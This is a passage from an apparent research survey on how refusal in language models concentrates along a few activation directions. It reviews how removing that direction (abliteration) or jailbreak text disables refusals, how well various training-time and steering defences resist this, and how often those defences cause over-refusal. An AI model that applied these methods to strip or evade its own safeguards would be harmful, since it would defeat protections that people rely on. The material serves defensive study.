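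There is little public evidence on how well activation monitors do at that task. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. Anthropic runs monitors in production that translate a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That judgment does not cover the linear probes in Constitutional Classifiers++, which have a narrower job and have been tested far more.

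## Why is refusal so concentrated, and can training change that?

Chat models learn to refuse from examples, and many of those examples begin with the same few words, which may be one reason why removing a single direction can disable refusal. Developers can make refusal harder to remove by changing how they train it. In the best published result so far, a defence cut average harm scores from 0.50 to 0.08 across eight open models. But that defence has not been tested against every kind of attack, and some other defences make models refuse harmless requests or give useless answers.

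### How repeated openings could create one direction

In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) starts from the way developers teach refusal by supervised fine-tuning. They give the model a harmful request and train it to predict a refusal, token by token. If the refusal begins with token $r$, the penalty on the first token is $-\log p(r)$, and its gradient at the model's final activation is

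$$\mathbf{g} = -\mathbf{w}_r + \sum_k p_k \mathbf{w}_k$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_k$ is the output vector for token $k$, and $p_k$ is the probability the model currently gives that token. Training moves the activation against the gradient, towards $\mathbf{w}_r$ and away from the average vector of the tokens the model would otherwise produce. If every refusal starts with "I", training on requests about fraud, weapons and malware moves activations towards the same vector.

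Real training changes a model's activations only by changing its weights, so Labunets measured how training steps moved the activations in OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from Ai2. Labunets used 60 requests from each of seven datasets and took one tiny training step per request. Training the model to refuse moved activations along the refusal direction towards refusal, while training it to comply, or to produce random English words, moved them the opposite way. In the middle layer where the refusal direction works best, the main direction of these changes had an average cosine of 0.56 with the refusal direction (ignoring the sign). First-token training therefore accounts for a good part of the refusal direction, but not all.

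Ai2 has released versions of this model from several stages of its training, which give a rough history of how its refusals developed. The base model rarely refused, and removing its difference-in-means direction had almost no effect. After supervised fine-tuning, the model had a working refusal direction. Removing it stopped many more refusals after the later stages, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning, than it did after fine-tuning. The derivation above doesn't cover those later stages, so something in them may also add to the vulnerability.

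### Measuring concentration with stable rank

To measure how concentrated a set of vectors is, one can stack them as the rows of a matrix $M$ and compute its stable rank:

$$\mathrm{sr}(M) = \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots}{\sigma_1^2}$$

The numbers $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ are the matrix's singular values. Their squares show how much of the vectors' total squared length lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions, ordered from most to least. If all the vectors lie along one line, the stable rank is 1. If they spread equally over ten perpendicular directions, it is 10. (This differs from the dimension of the cones that Wollschläger and colleagues found. Stable rank describes how activations vary, while a cone contains directions that control refusal.)

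For the first tokens of a set of refusals, the stable rank has a simple formula. Let each refusal be a row with a 1 in the column for its first token and 0 everywhere else. The columns are perpendicular, because no refusal has two first tokens, and the squared length of each column is the number of refusals that begin with that token. For $N$ refusals, the squared lengths add up to $N$, so

$$\mathrm{sr}(E) = \frac{N}{\max_k c_k} = \frac{1}{\max_k f_k}$$

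where $c_k$ is the number of refusals that begin with token $k$ and $f_k$ is their share. In other words, the stable rank is one divided by the share of the commonest first token. If 800 of 1,000 refusals start with the same token, it is 1/0.8 = 1.25. If ten first tokens are equally common, it is 1/0.1 = 10. A few rare alternatives make no difference, because the stable rank stays at 1.25 even if the other 200 refusals all begin differently. A developer who wants more variety has to make the commonest opening less common.

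This formula describes the training targets, but the model's activations may not be as varied. In OLMo 2 1B, the activations for 60 harmful requests, measured relative to the average activation for harmless requests, had a stable rank of only about 1 to 3, out of a possible 60. Labunets then paired 80 harmful requests with refusals that used between one and 16 different first tokens. Using more first tokens raised the stable rank of the gradients. The increase soon levelled off at the last layer, but the stable rank roughly doubled as the gradients propagated back to the middle layers, so the variety in the targets reached the part of the network where refusal is vulnerable.

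### Do varied openings protect a model?

In the main fine-tuning experiment, Labunets took 40 harmless chemistry questions that OLMo 2 1B would normally answer and trained copies of the model to refuse them. Each copy's training refusals began with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens, each used equally often. Labunets trained each copy until it refused at least 60% of the questions, so that all copies started from a similar refusal rate. Copies with more varied openings had activations with a higher stable rank, and removing the difference-in-means direction stopped fewer of their refusals.

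Because the questions were the same in every copy, the openings are the likely cause. The test also favoured the attacker, since it measured the damage on the same questions it used to estimate each direction. But it involved only 40 questions and one 1-billion-parameter model, and it removed only one direction. Winninger found in experiments on Qwen 3 that removing several directions can work where removing one does not, and varied openings may only force an attacker to remove several. Labunets warns that varied refusals alone are unlikely to be a complete defence.

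*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) offers some independent support. It compares versions of a small model whose developers built safety into the pretraining data in different ways. Versions that relied on a narrow style of refusal lost many refusals when the refusal direction was removed, while versions that combined several kinds of safety data were the most resilient. The study can't show that variety in refusals was the cause, because the versions also differed in other ways and it used only 100 prompts per model.

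### Longer refusals

In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) changed the whole refusal instead of only its opening. They trained three models on 4,289 harmful requests with "extended" refusals and 5,711 harmless requests with ordinary answers. An extended refusal gives a neutral overview of the topic, then declines, then explains the ethical reasons. Since an overview of phishing starts differently from one of shoplifting, this training should also make the first tokens of refusals more varied.

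The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each model refused before and after its refusal direction was removed, and its accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Model | Refusals, original model | Refusals, extended training | MMLU, original model | MMLU, extended training | MMLU, extended training, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0 → 20.7 | 100.0 → 92.7 | 47.5 | 46.4 | 41.8 |
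| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1 → 15.1 | 100.0 → 90.9 | 65.6 | 65.0 | 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8 → 13.6 | 100.0 → 96.7 | 60.9 | 59.6 | 54.4 |

The training itself lowered MMLU scores by at most 1.3 points. In two of the three models, removing the direction afterwards lowered them by about five more points, so the edit harmed the model more and was less effective as an attack.

These refusal rates may overstate how often the models refused. Abu Shairah and colleagues asked a judge model whether each answer was safe, so an edited model that gave the harmless overview and then stopped would count as refusing. Up to 11% of the edited models' answers were incoherent, and incoherent answers are usually safe too. The researchers did not measure over-refusal and acknowledge that users may find the longer refusals tiresome.

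They propose that extended refusals spread the safety signal over many dimensions, so removing one direction no longer brings harmful and harmless requests together. Their measurements support this better for Qwen than for Llama. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, removing the direction reduced the distance between the average harmful and harmless activations by 38% in the original model and 13% after extended training. In Llama 2 7B, the reductions were 26% and 18%. That difference is small given that, with the direction removed, extended training raised Llama's refusal rate from 21% to 93%, so something else probably contributed.

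### Training a model to refuse without the direction

A developer can also remove the refusal direction during training and teach the model to refuse anyway. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (2024), Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues proposed this as a defence against both text attacks and edits, because they had evidence that text attacks also suppress the direction.

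Researchers ran four kinds of text attack on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B and kept the attacks that succeeded. On average, these attacks shifted the activations against the refusal direction far more than chance would predict. The researchers then gave the models the same attack texts but reset each activation's position along the refusal direction to the average for the original requests. This largely disabled all four kinds of attack, with no visible loss of quality in the answers.

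If the attacks had left that position unchanged, resetting it would have had little effect. This is good causal evidence that the attacks succeed partly by lowering the refusal signal, and it extends what Arditi and colleagues observed with one attack string on Qwen 1.8B. The experiment doesn't show that the attacks act on this direction first. An attack might make a request look harmless in an early layer, which would then lower the refusal signal.

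The training method, refusal feature adversarial training, minimises the following loss, where $x$ is a harmful request, $y$ a refusal, and $(x', y')$ a harmless request with a helpful answer:

$$L = -p\,\log P(y \mid x, \text{direction removed}) - (1-p)\,\log P(y \mid x) - \log P(y' \mid x')$$

With probability $p$, the model has to refuse without the refusal direction. Training also changes the direction, so the method re-estimates it every four steps. This adds about half as many runs of the model as ordinary fine-tuning uses. Another method, which searches for new attack texts during training, needed more than 2,500 times as many runs.

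Yu and colleagues compared the method with ordinary refusal training on the same data. The table gives attack success rates in percent, with the four text attacks averaged.

| Model and attack | Original model | Ordinary refusal training | Refusal feature adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, text attacks | 17 | 17 | 8 |
| Llama 3 8B, direction removed | 53 | 51 | 10 |
| Mistral 7B, text attacks | 71 | 42 | 18 |
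| Mistral 7B, direction removed | 86 | 70 | 21 |
| Gemma 7B, text attacks | 35 | 26 | 9 |
| Gemma 7B, direction removed | 93 | 44 | 19 |

In Gemma 7B, training on more refusal data alone halved the success of removing the direction, even though that training did not simulate the edit. The extended-refusal study did not include ordinary refusal training as a control, so part of the benefit it reported may have come from extra refusal training rather than from longer refusals.

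The side effects looked small. MMLU scores fell by at most 0.7 points. Mistral 7B answered 88% of the harmless but dangerous-sounding requests in XSTest, down from 92%, but ordinary refusal training caused the same drop. XSTest may understate how often the model refuses other harmless requests, because the training data included 150 XSTest examples.

Some text attacks still worked, particularly ones that led the model to answer in another language or in very informal English. Yu and colleagues attribute this to having estimated the refusal direction from plain English instructions. A model trained this way learns to refuse without relying on one estimate of the direction, but it may remain vulnerable along directions that the estimate misses.

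In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2026) use a related method called abliteration-resistant tuning. During training, it tests the refusal direction at every layer and prepares the model for the most damaging removal. The success rate of attacks that removed the direction fell from 93% to 49%. When the method was added to models that already had another defence, the rate fell from 80% to 64% with one defence and from 76% to 55% with the other. Kuo and colleagues describe the method as only an initial approach.

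### Activation consistency training for reasoning models

Reasoning models pose a further difficulty because, as Yong and Bach found, their own reasoning can lead them to comply. Training them on full refusals also means training on long chains of thought. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) avoids this by training the model's activations just before the reasoning begins.

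Each training example pairs a plainly worded harmful request with a version that someone has reworded to get past refusal. Both versions end with the same few tokens from the chat template, usually about six. At these tokens, the method trains the activations for the reworded request to match those that the original model computes for the plain one:

$$L = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{t} \lVert \mathbf{h}_{\text{new}}(\text{reworded})_{\ell,t} - \mathbf{h}_{\text{original}}(\text{plain})_{\ell,t} \rVert^2$$

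The sums cover all layers $\ell$ and shared tokens $t$. The model learns to treat the disguised request as it already treats the plain one, so the method helps only if the original model refuses the plain request.

Shah and colleagues applied activation consistency training to five reasoning models with roughly 1.7 to 20 billion parameters, including Qwen3 8B and GPT-OSS 20B, using only about 100 such pairs and 100 harmless requests for each. Fixed text attacks then succeeded at most 4% of the time on four of the five. The researchers also trained a separate attacker model against each defended model. These attackers succeeded almost every time on the undefended models, but almost never on three of the five defended ones. A comparison method trained the models to produce the right answers and reasoning instead of the right activations, and it was less reliable against these attackers. Activation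 consistency training also protected four of the five models from prompt injection better than the comparison method did, but neither method worked well on a small Gemma 4 model.

The two methods differed most clearly when the researchers replaced the defended model's chain of thought with one that argued for complying. Models trained on answers often followed that reasoning, while models trained on activations usually still refused, apparently because their refusal was determined before the reasoning began.

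However, this defence is also highly concentrated. Shah and colleagues averaged the changes that training had made to the activations to get a single direction. Adding it to the undefended Qwen3 8B made that model refuse most disguised requests, and subtracting it from the defended model made most of them succeed again. These results suggest that training shifted every activation in largely the same way. The method therefore makes refusal harder to bypass with text, but anyone with white-box access can still bypass it using a single direction.

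Accuracy on MMLU fell by a few points, but this is little evidence about over-refusal. Training a model to look past the stated purpose of a request could make it refuse legitimate requests, because a chemistry teacher may word a question much like someone pretending to be one.

### Making the averages uninformative

INSEP, the defence that Brugere and colleagues propose, targets the estimate on which the attack depends. It trains the model to bring harmful and harmless requests together along the difference-in-means direction. At each layer, it measures their separation as

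$$d = \frac{(m_{\text{harmful}} - m_{\text{harmless}})^2}{v_{\text{harmful}} + v_{\text{harmless}}}$$

where $m$ and $v$ are the mean and variance of each group's position along the direction. Every training step picks the harmful and harmless requests that are currently easiest to tell apart and reduces their separation. Other parts of the loss train the model to keep its existing refusals and its normal answers to harmless requests, since a model could otherwise achieve low separation by losing the ability to refuse.

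In Llama 3.2 1B, the gap between the two averages fell from 2.13 to 0.09, while the typical spread within each group grew from 0.39 to 1.33. The direction's AUROC dropped from 0.997 to 0.488, which is about chance. A different linear direction, which corrects for variation within each group, still separated the groups with an AUROC of 0.999. Removing that direction from the trained model gave a harm score of 0.036, against 0.395 for the undefended model. This direction seems to reflect what a request is about rather than whether the model will refuse it.

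A model can still refuse harmful requests when their average matches that of harmless ones. As a toy example, suppose that harmless requests lie at $y = 0$, half of the harmful ones lie at $y = 2$ and the other half at $y = -2$, and the model refuses whenever $y$ is further than 1 from zero. Both groups average zero, so difference-in-means finds nothing along $y$. But removing $y$ would still disable every refusal, and an attacker who searched directly for a direction with that effect would soon find it.

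Brugere and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test an attacker who searches again on the defended model in this way. Wollschläger and colleagues have shown that such searches work on undefended models. INSEP normally protects only the last token of the prompt, and an attacker who also considered earlier tokens raised the harm score for Llama 3.2 1B to 0.33. Extending the protection to the last five tokens reduced the score to 0.13 but took more than three times as many training steps.

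In Qwen2.5 7B, about half of INSEP's benefit came from parts of the training other than reducing the separation, mainly practice at refusing. Plain removal of the direction gave a harm score of 0.80 without a defence and 0.05 with INSEP. When the researchers took the separation measure out of the training, the score was 0.43.

### The defences under the same attacks

The original tests of most of these methods used only one kind of edit. Brugere and colleagues retrained seven defences on eight open models and tested them against the same five attacks. Four of the attacks edit the model's weights, and the fifth writes the start of the model's answer. The table compares four of the defences with the undefended models. Harm scores run from 0 to 1 and are averages over the eight models. The overall score multiplies safety (one minus harm) by the lowest of the model's scores for coherence, directness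 and willingness to answer harmless requests, and by the share of its MMLU accuracy that it kept.

| Training | Harm after plain removal | Harm, average of five attacks | Highest over-refusal on any model | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.50 | 10% | 0.47 |
| Refusal feature adversarial training | 0.64 | 0.59 | 7% | 0.39 |
| Abliteration-resistant tuning | 0.37 | 0.35 | 17% | 0.56 |
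| Latent adversarial training | 0.44 | 0.23 | 87% | 0.52 |
| INSEP | 0.08 | 0.08 | 22% | 0.80 |

Refusal feature adversarial training did far worse here than in its original tests. It lowered the overall score on five of the eight models, compared with leaving them undefended. It raised the score from 0.25 to 0.37 on Mistral 7B, the only model size and family in both studies. The two studies differ in their models and in how the attacker chose the edit, and neither isolates the reason their results disagree. The method's strong results in 2024 are therefore not evidence that it will protect other models.

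Abliteration-resistant tuning helped on average, partly by making some models evasive. After this tuning, only 67% of Llama 3.2 1B's answers addressed the question directly. When asked how to write a controversial blog headline, for example, the model replied that it didn't know what the user meant by "controversial". A classifier that detects only harmful content would count such answers as successes.

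Latent adversarial training trains a model to withstand harmful changes to its activations in general, not specifically the loss of one direction. It greatly reduced harm under some attacks but hardly at all when the direction was simply removed. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) suggests a possible reason. In Llama 2 7B, this training made the difference between harmful and harmless requests *more* concentrated, with over 54% of the variance in one component and about 74% in two. By the formula above, the stable rank is therefore below about 1.9. On Llama 3.2 1B, the training also made the model refuse 87% of harmless requests, so its lower average harm score is partly due to over-refusal.

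INSEP had the best overall score on all eight models and preserved nearly all of their MMLU accuracy. Its main drawback was over-refusal, which reached 22% on Phi-4 and rose from 4% to 11% on OLMo 2 1B. Its developers designed the comparison and ran the rival methods at their default settings, which may have favoured INSEP. However, they also tried 100 versions of several defences on Qwen2.5 7B, and the best rival scored 0.76, below INSEP's 0.86 at its default settings. The comparison did not include extended refusals or activation consistency training.

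All seven defences failed against an attacker who retrains the model. On Llama 3.2 1B, further training on harmful examples brought every defended model's harm score to within 0.07 of the undefended model's. For a model with open weights, even the best defence only makes one low-effort attack less effective, and a determined attacker can use another. The defences could be more useful when an operator keeps control of the weights but worries about tampered steering vectors or text attacks.

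Newer models do not reliably resist the edit either. Across Young's five pairs of older and newer releases, the share of refusals that remained after direction-based removal ranged from one percentage point lower in the newer model to 37 points higher. Developers therefore have to test each release, checking its answers to harmless requests as well as its refusals.

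## Which protections work without retraining the model?

Developers can also defend a finished model by strengthening its refusal direction. This requires example requests and some linear algebra, but no further training. In tests on open models, such methods often cut the success rate of text attacks by more than half with little loss of general ability. The hard part is increasing refusals of harmful requests without affecting harmless ones, and a method can do this only as well as it can tell the two apart. Researchers know much less about how well these defences work against attackers who adapt to them.

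### Amplifying refusal in the weights

To remove a refusal direction $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ permanently, an editor replaces each weight matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream with $(I - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^\top)W$. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, propose the opposite edit, which they call rank-one safety injection:

$$W' = W + \alpha\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}\,\bar{\mathbf{w}}^\top$$

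Here $\bar{\mathbf{w}}$ is the average of the rows of $W$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. For an input $\mathbf{z}$, the output changes from $W\mathbf{z}$ to $W\mathbf{z} + \alpha(\bar{\mathbf{w}} \cdot \mathbf{z})\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}$, where $\bar{\mathbf{w}} \cdot \mathbf{z}$ is the average of the entries of $W\mathbf{z}$. The push along the refusal direction therefore varies with the input, and it points away from refusal if that average is negative. The formula doesn't guarantee more refusals, so the edit needs testing.

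Refusals increased in the tests. The researchers estimated a direction for each of nine chat models from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless requests. The table gives percentages before and after the edit for six of the models. The researchers used Llama Guard 3 to classify the answers to plain harmful requests. The text attacks come from WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests.

| Model | Safe answers to harmful requests | Success of text attacks | Harmless requests answered | MMLU |
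|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 90.4 → 99.3 | 91.8 → 58.8 | 98.6 → 91.4 | 45.8 → 45.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 79.5 → 92.7 | 18.7 → 7.5 | 99.2 → 95.9 | 46.0 → 45.4 |
| Yi 6B | 81.3 → 99.5 | 89.4 → 44.6 | 99.6 → 97.7 | 61.6 → 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.8 → 100.0 | 90.7 → 36.7 | 100.0 → 99.0 | 71.8 → 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2 → 99.1 | 14.8 → 1.8 | 99.6 → 99.6 | 68.0 → 67.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 98.9 → 100.0 | 81.2 → 43.9 | 100.0 → 99.4 | 78.8 → 78.9 |

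Disguised requests still often succeeded against the Qwen and Yi models. The edit hurt the smallest models most. Qwen2.5 0.5B also lost 4.4 points on BoolQ, a reading comprehension test. The table probably understates over-refusal, because the harmless requests were ordinary instructions rather than ones that merely sound dangerous.

TruthfulQA scores rose by 0.7 to 2.9 points in all nine models. Removing the refusal direction had lowered these scores in all 13 models that Arditi and colleagues tested. These results suggest that the direction helps models correct falsehoods as well as refuse requests.

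Abu Shairah and colleagues also tried the edit on four Dolphin models, which their developers had fine-tuned to comply with everything. These models refuse too little to yield a good direction, so the researchers first gave them a system prompt that told them to refuse, estimated the direction, and then removed the prompt. Safe answers from the Dolphin version of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 65.8% to 100%. But one set of text attacks still succeeded against that model 82.3% of the time, down from 90.3%, so a perfect score on plain requests is weak evidence that a model will resist disguised ones. In the other three models, a direction estimated without the system prompt made the answers less safe.

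### Steering only when a detector fires

Stronger steering towards refusal requires a way to spare harmless requests. When Bosco and Srinivasan steered Falcon-Mamba 7B towards refusal on every request, it refused 86% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, up from 12% without steering. They therefore added a linear probe that runs once per request and estimates the probability that the request is harmful. They steer the model only when that probability exceeds a threshold.

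With the gate, over-refusal went back to 12%. The success rates of three kinds of text attack fell from 98% to 5%, from 87% to 16.5%, and, for role-play, from 81.5% to 30%. A better detector would not have helped against role-play, because those attacks also succeeded 30% of the time when the steering was always on, so the steering itself didn't fully control the answers. In Mistral 7B, the gate gave no improvement against role-play.

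The gate also reduced the success rate of the first kind of attack in the other architectures, from 98% to 14% in Mistral 7B, from 25% to 0% in Llama 3.1 8B, and from 47.5% to 27.5% in RWKV-6. None of these models refused more harmless requests, but the researchers had trained the detectors to let those same requests through. The gated Falcon-Mamba refused 46.3% of a harder set of harmless requests.

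Bosco and Srinivasan also tried replacing the steering with a fixed refusal message that the system sends whenever the same detector fires, and this worked just as well. They therefore present the gate as evidence that the direction controls refusal in each architecture, not as a better defence. A developer with a good detector can block the request, as the combined probes and classifiers in commercial systems do.

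A gate can't respond to an attack that its detector misses, and one widely known attack text made the RWKV-6 detector miss every harmful request. Detectors can also raise false alarms. Those trained only on plain requests learned to recognise the wrapping that attackers put around a request, and in both transformers and in the hybrid model Zamba2 they flagged every harmless request wrapped this way. Adding wrapped harmless requests to the training data stopped these false alarms everywhere except at one of Zamba2's two steering sites.

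In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier gated method, conditional activation steering, on three models that normally solved 79 to 96% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. With the gate, the models solved none. The researchers' explanation is that the gate misclassified the problems as malicious requests.

### A gate for images and video

D'Incà and colleagues found that a refusal direction from text also works on images, and they used it to build a gate. They subtract the component that all images share, then check whether the remainder points towards refusal. If it does, they move the activation further along the refusal direction; otherwise, they leave it unchanged. The step length is the distance to the nearer of two averages, one for text requests that the model accepted and one for those it refused. Checking which way the remainder points is in effect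 classification, although they describe the method as steering without an explicit classification step.

The table shows the percentage of images that each of five models refused to caption, and its score on MMMU, a test of reasoning about images, before and after the change.

| Model | Unsafe images refused | Safe images refused | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 → 43.3 | 0.1 → 1.3 | 39.8 → 39.8 |
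| Molmo2 8B | 0.2 → 68.1 | 0.1 → 7.3 | 50.1 → 50.1 |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 11.2 → 70.4 | 0.5 → 10.3 | 51.3 → 51.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2 → 78.5 | 0.1 → 2.2 | 50.8 → 50.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9 → 51.1 | 0.1 → 0.6 | 50.8 → 38.2 |

Qwen3.5 refused the smallest share of safe images but lost a quarter of its MMMU score, so a captioning test can miss serious losses on other tasks. Without the subtraction step, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of the safe images because the sign check treated nearly every image as harmful.

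The method also worked on unsafe videos paired with innocent-sounding questions, raising the refusal rate from 28.8% to 88.2% in Qwen3-VL but only from 4.7% to 11.9% in InternVL 3.5.

### AlphaSteer's null-space constraint

AlphaSteer replaces the yes-or-no gate with a push that depends smoothly on the activation. Sheng and colleagues compute the steering vector as $\Delta\mathbf{x}$, where $\Delta$ is a matrix, and look for a $\Delta$ that gives zero for harmless requests and the refusal vector $\mathbf{r}$ for malicious ones:

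$$\Delta H_{\text{harmless}} = 0, \qquad \Delta H_{\text{malicious}} \approx R$$

The columns of each $H$ are activations from example requests, and every column of $R$ is $\mathbf{r}$. To meet the first condition, $\Delta$ is written as $\tilde{\Delta}P$. The matrix $P$ keeps only the part of an activation that lies in the null space, the directions in which the harmless examples have no component. The matrix $\tilde{\Delta}$ is then fitted by regression on the malicious examples.

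Suppose the harmless examples are (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0). Only their first coordinate is nonzero, so $P$ sets that coordinate to zero. A malicious request at (2, 1) becomes (0, 1), which $\tilde{\Delta}$ can map to the full refusal vector, while a harmless request at (5, 0) becomes (0, 0) and gets no push. A disguised malicious request at (2, 0.4) gets 40% of the push, and one at (2, 0) gets none. Real harmless activations vary slightly in almost every direction, so the researchers treat the directions with the least variation as having none. The push on harmless requests is then small but not zero.

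The table compares AlphaSteer with adding the same refusal vector to every request, in tests of seven kinds of text attack on 100 harmful questions. It also shows the share of harmless XSTest requests answered. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Attack success: no steering | Plain vector | AlphaSteer | XSTest answered: no steering | Plain vector | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52 | 0 | 8 | 92.4 | 4.0 | 91.2 |
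| Qwen2.5 7B | 79 | 0 | 3 | 97.2 | 71.6 | 95.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 75 | 1 | 2 | 82.0 | 6.0 | 79.2 |

AlphaSteer protected the models slightly less than the plain vector did, but kept nearly all of their usefulness. It changed GSM8K scores by at most three points, whereas the plain vector cut them from 96% to 1% in Qwen and from 79% to zero in Gemma. Even with AlphaSteer, one of the seven attacks succeeded 37% of the time on Llama, which the averages don't show.

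The constraint covers only the kinds of harmless request in the sample. An unusual harmless request could fall partly in the null space and get a push towards refusal. An attack that resembles the harmless examples closely enough would get almost no push. Sheng and colleagues also say they don't know whether the method works on reasoning models or much larger ones.

### Tying the answer to the judgment of harm

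The methods above change how strongly a model refuses, whereas *LLM-VA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changes what the decision to refuse depends on. It fits two linear classifiers at each layer, one that separates answered requests from refused ones and one that separates benign requests from toxic ones. The classifiers' weights give an answer direction $\mathbf{v}_a$ and a benign direction $\mathbf{v}_b$, which are nearly perpendicular. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmfulness and refusal have different directions.

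Perpendicular directions don't justify Zhang and colleagues' inference that models make the two decisions independently. If harmful requests lie at (2, 2) and harmless ones at (0, 0), the axes are perpendicular, yet knowing one coordinate is enough to determine the other.

The edit doesn't need that inference. In the paper's notation, where inputs multiply the matrix from the left, the new weights are

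$$W' = W + \left(\frac{\sigma_a}{\sigma_b} W\mathbf{v}_b - W\mathbf{v}_a\right)\mathbf{v}_a^\top$$

Here $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_b$ measure how much activations vary along each direction. Multiplying both sides by $\mathbf{v}_a$ gives $W'\mathbf{v}_a = (\sigma_a/\sigma_b)W\mathbf{v}_b$. After rescaling, the layer's output now has the same component along the answering direction as it used to have along the "benign" direction. An edit to one layer changes the inputs to later ones, so the researchers repeat the procedure for up to 30 rounds and keep the version that does best on validation data.

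The tests covered 12 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using harmful requests that the original models tended to answer and harmless ones they tended to refuse. On average, editing the models reduced attack success by about 18.5 points and over-refusal by 22. Steering that only turns refusal up or down usually improves one and worsens the other. The edited models kept about 96% of their original performance on six general tests and 91.6% on mathematics.

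The average F1 score, which reflects both kinds of error, rose from 0.56 to 0.77. AlphaSteer reached about 0.69 on the same requests, a smaller gain than its own paper suggests, though its competitors ran this comparison. The results come from single runs with only about 50 test requests per dataset, and performance on new datasets varied. Some small models also got worse after too many rounds of editing.

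### Do these defences share the weakness they address?

For rank-one safety injection, algebra gives most of the answer. Because $(I - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^\top)\hat{\mathbf{r}} = 0$,

$$(I - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^\top)(W + \alpha\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}\,\bar{\mathbf{w}}^\top) = (I - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^\top)W$$

Removing the direction from a strengthened model leaves the same weights as removing it from the original, so the injection adds no resistance to that edit. Abu Shairah and colleagues don't test this edit in their main experiments, and neither do the papers on the other defences here. The closest experimental evidence comes from Shah and colleagues, who undid most of the protection from activation consistency training by subtracting one direction.

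There is more evidence about attackers who can send only text. Bosco and Srinivasan let an automated attack optimise its text against the gated system. On Falcon-Mamba, the detector still caught all 100 attacks, and 1% succeeded. On a transformer, the attack success rate rose from 3.7% to 15.3%. This increase came from weakening the detector, since the same kind of attack failed when the steering was always on.

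LLM-VA may introduce a new weakness. Zhang and colleagues warn that anyone who can alter the model's internal representation of how harmful a request is could get past the defence, though they haven't tested this. The concern is realistic, because persuasive wording made the harmfulness reading less accurate in all 15 models that Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar examined. The coupling would also make a harmfulness probe less useful as a backup, because the same misreading could make both the model and the probe fail.

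### Removing the harmful part of a steering vector

When developers steer a model for other reasons and weaken its refusals by accident, removing the refusal direction from the steering vector undoes only a small part of the change in attack success, as Li and colleagues found. Li and Kasneci instead search for the direction whose removal helps most. For a steering vector $\mathbf{v}$ and a candidate direction $\hat{\mathbf{u}}$, the corrected vector is

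$$\mathbf{v}^* = \lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert\,\frac{\mathbf{v} - (\hat{\mathbf{u}} \cdot \mathbf{v})\,\hat{\mathbf{u}}}{\lVert\mathbf{v} - (\hat{\mathbf{u}} \cdot \mathbf{v})\,\hat{\mathbf{u}}\rVert}$$

The search adjusts $\hat{\mathbf{u}}$ to make words such as "cannot" more likely at the start of answers to harmful requests. The corrected vector must keep the intended effect on the model's output and must not make the model more likely to refuse harmless requests. Whenever the search violates one of these constraints, the penalty for that constraint increases.

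The table gives attack success in percent, averaged over three traits and seven conditions, with each vector at its normal length.

| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed | Intended effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 | 104.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 | 87.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 | 112.6 |

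The search used only three simple text attacks, but the corrected vectors also worked against three automated ones. Refusals of ordinary harmless requests didn't increase. On XSTest, refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones rose by at most 3.2 points over the unsteered model.

Li and Kasneci conclude that the part of a vector that harms safety is largely separable from the part that produces the intended effect. The safety results support a practical version of this claim, but the corrected vectors must also strengthen refusal, because attack success in both Qwen models fell below its level without any steering. The figures above 100% may arise because the method stretches the corrected vector back to its original length. If the cosine between $\mathbf{v}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{u}}$ is 0.4, for example, stretching makes the remaining part 9% longer.

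Removing one direction was enough here. In a test on Qwen2.5 7B, removing two directions reduced attack success slightly more but cut the intended effect by more than half, and removing four or eight was no better than removing one. The best direction differed between traits, with cosine similarities from 0.24 to 0.84, so a developer has to run the search for each new vector. The search took 90 to 120 minutes on a single data-centre chip. Without either constraint, false refusals in Llama 3.1 8B rose by 50 points.

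### Which attackers do these protections stop?

Amplified refusal, gates, AlphaSteer and LLM-VA mainly protect against people who can only send text to a model that someone else runs. Correcting a steering vector protects the model's operator from its own mistakes. It might also help with a vector from an outside supplier, but Li and Kasneci did not test vectors designed to cause harm. An intruder who can edit activations could counteract any of these defences by shifting the activations in the opposite direction.

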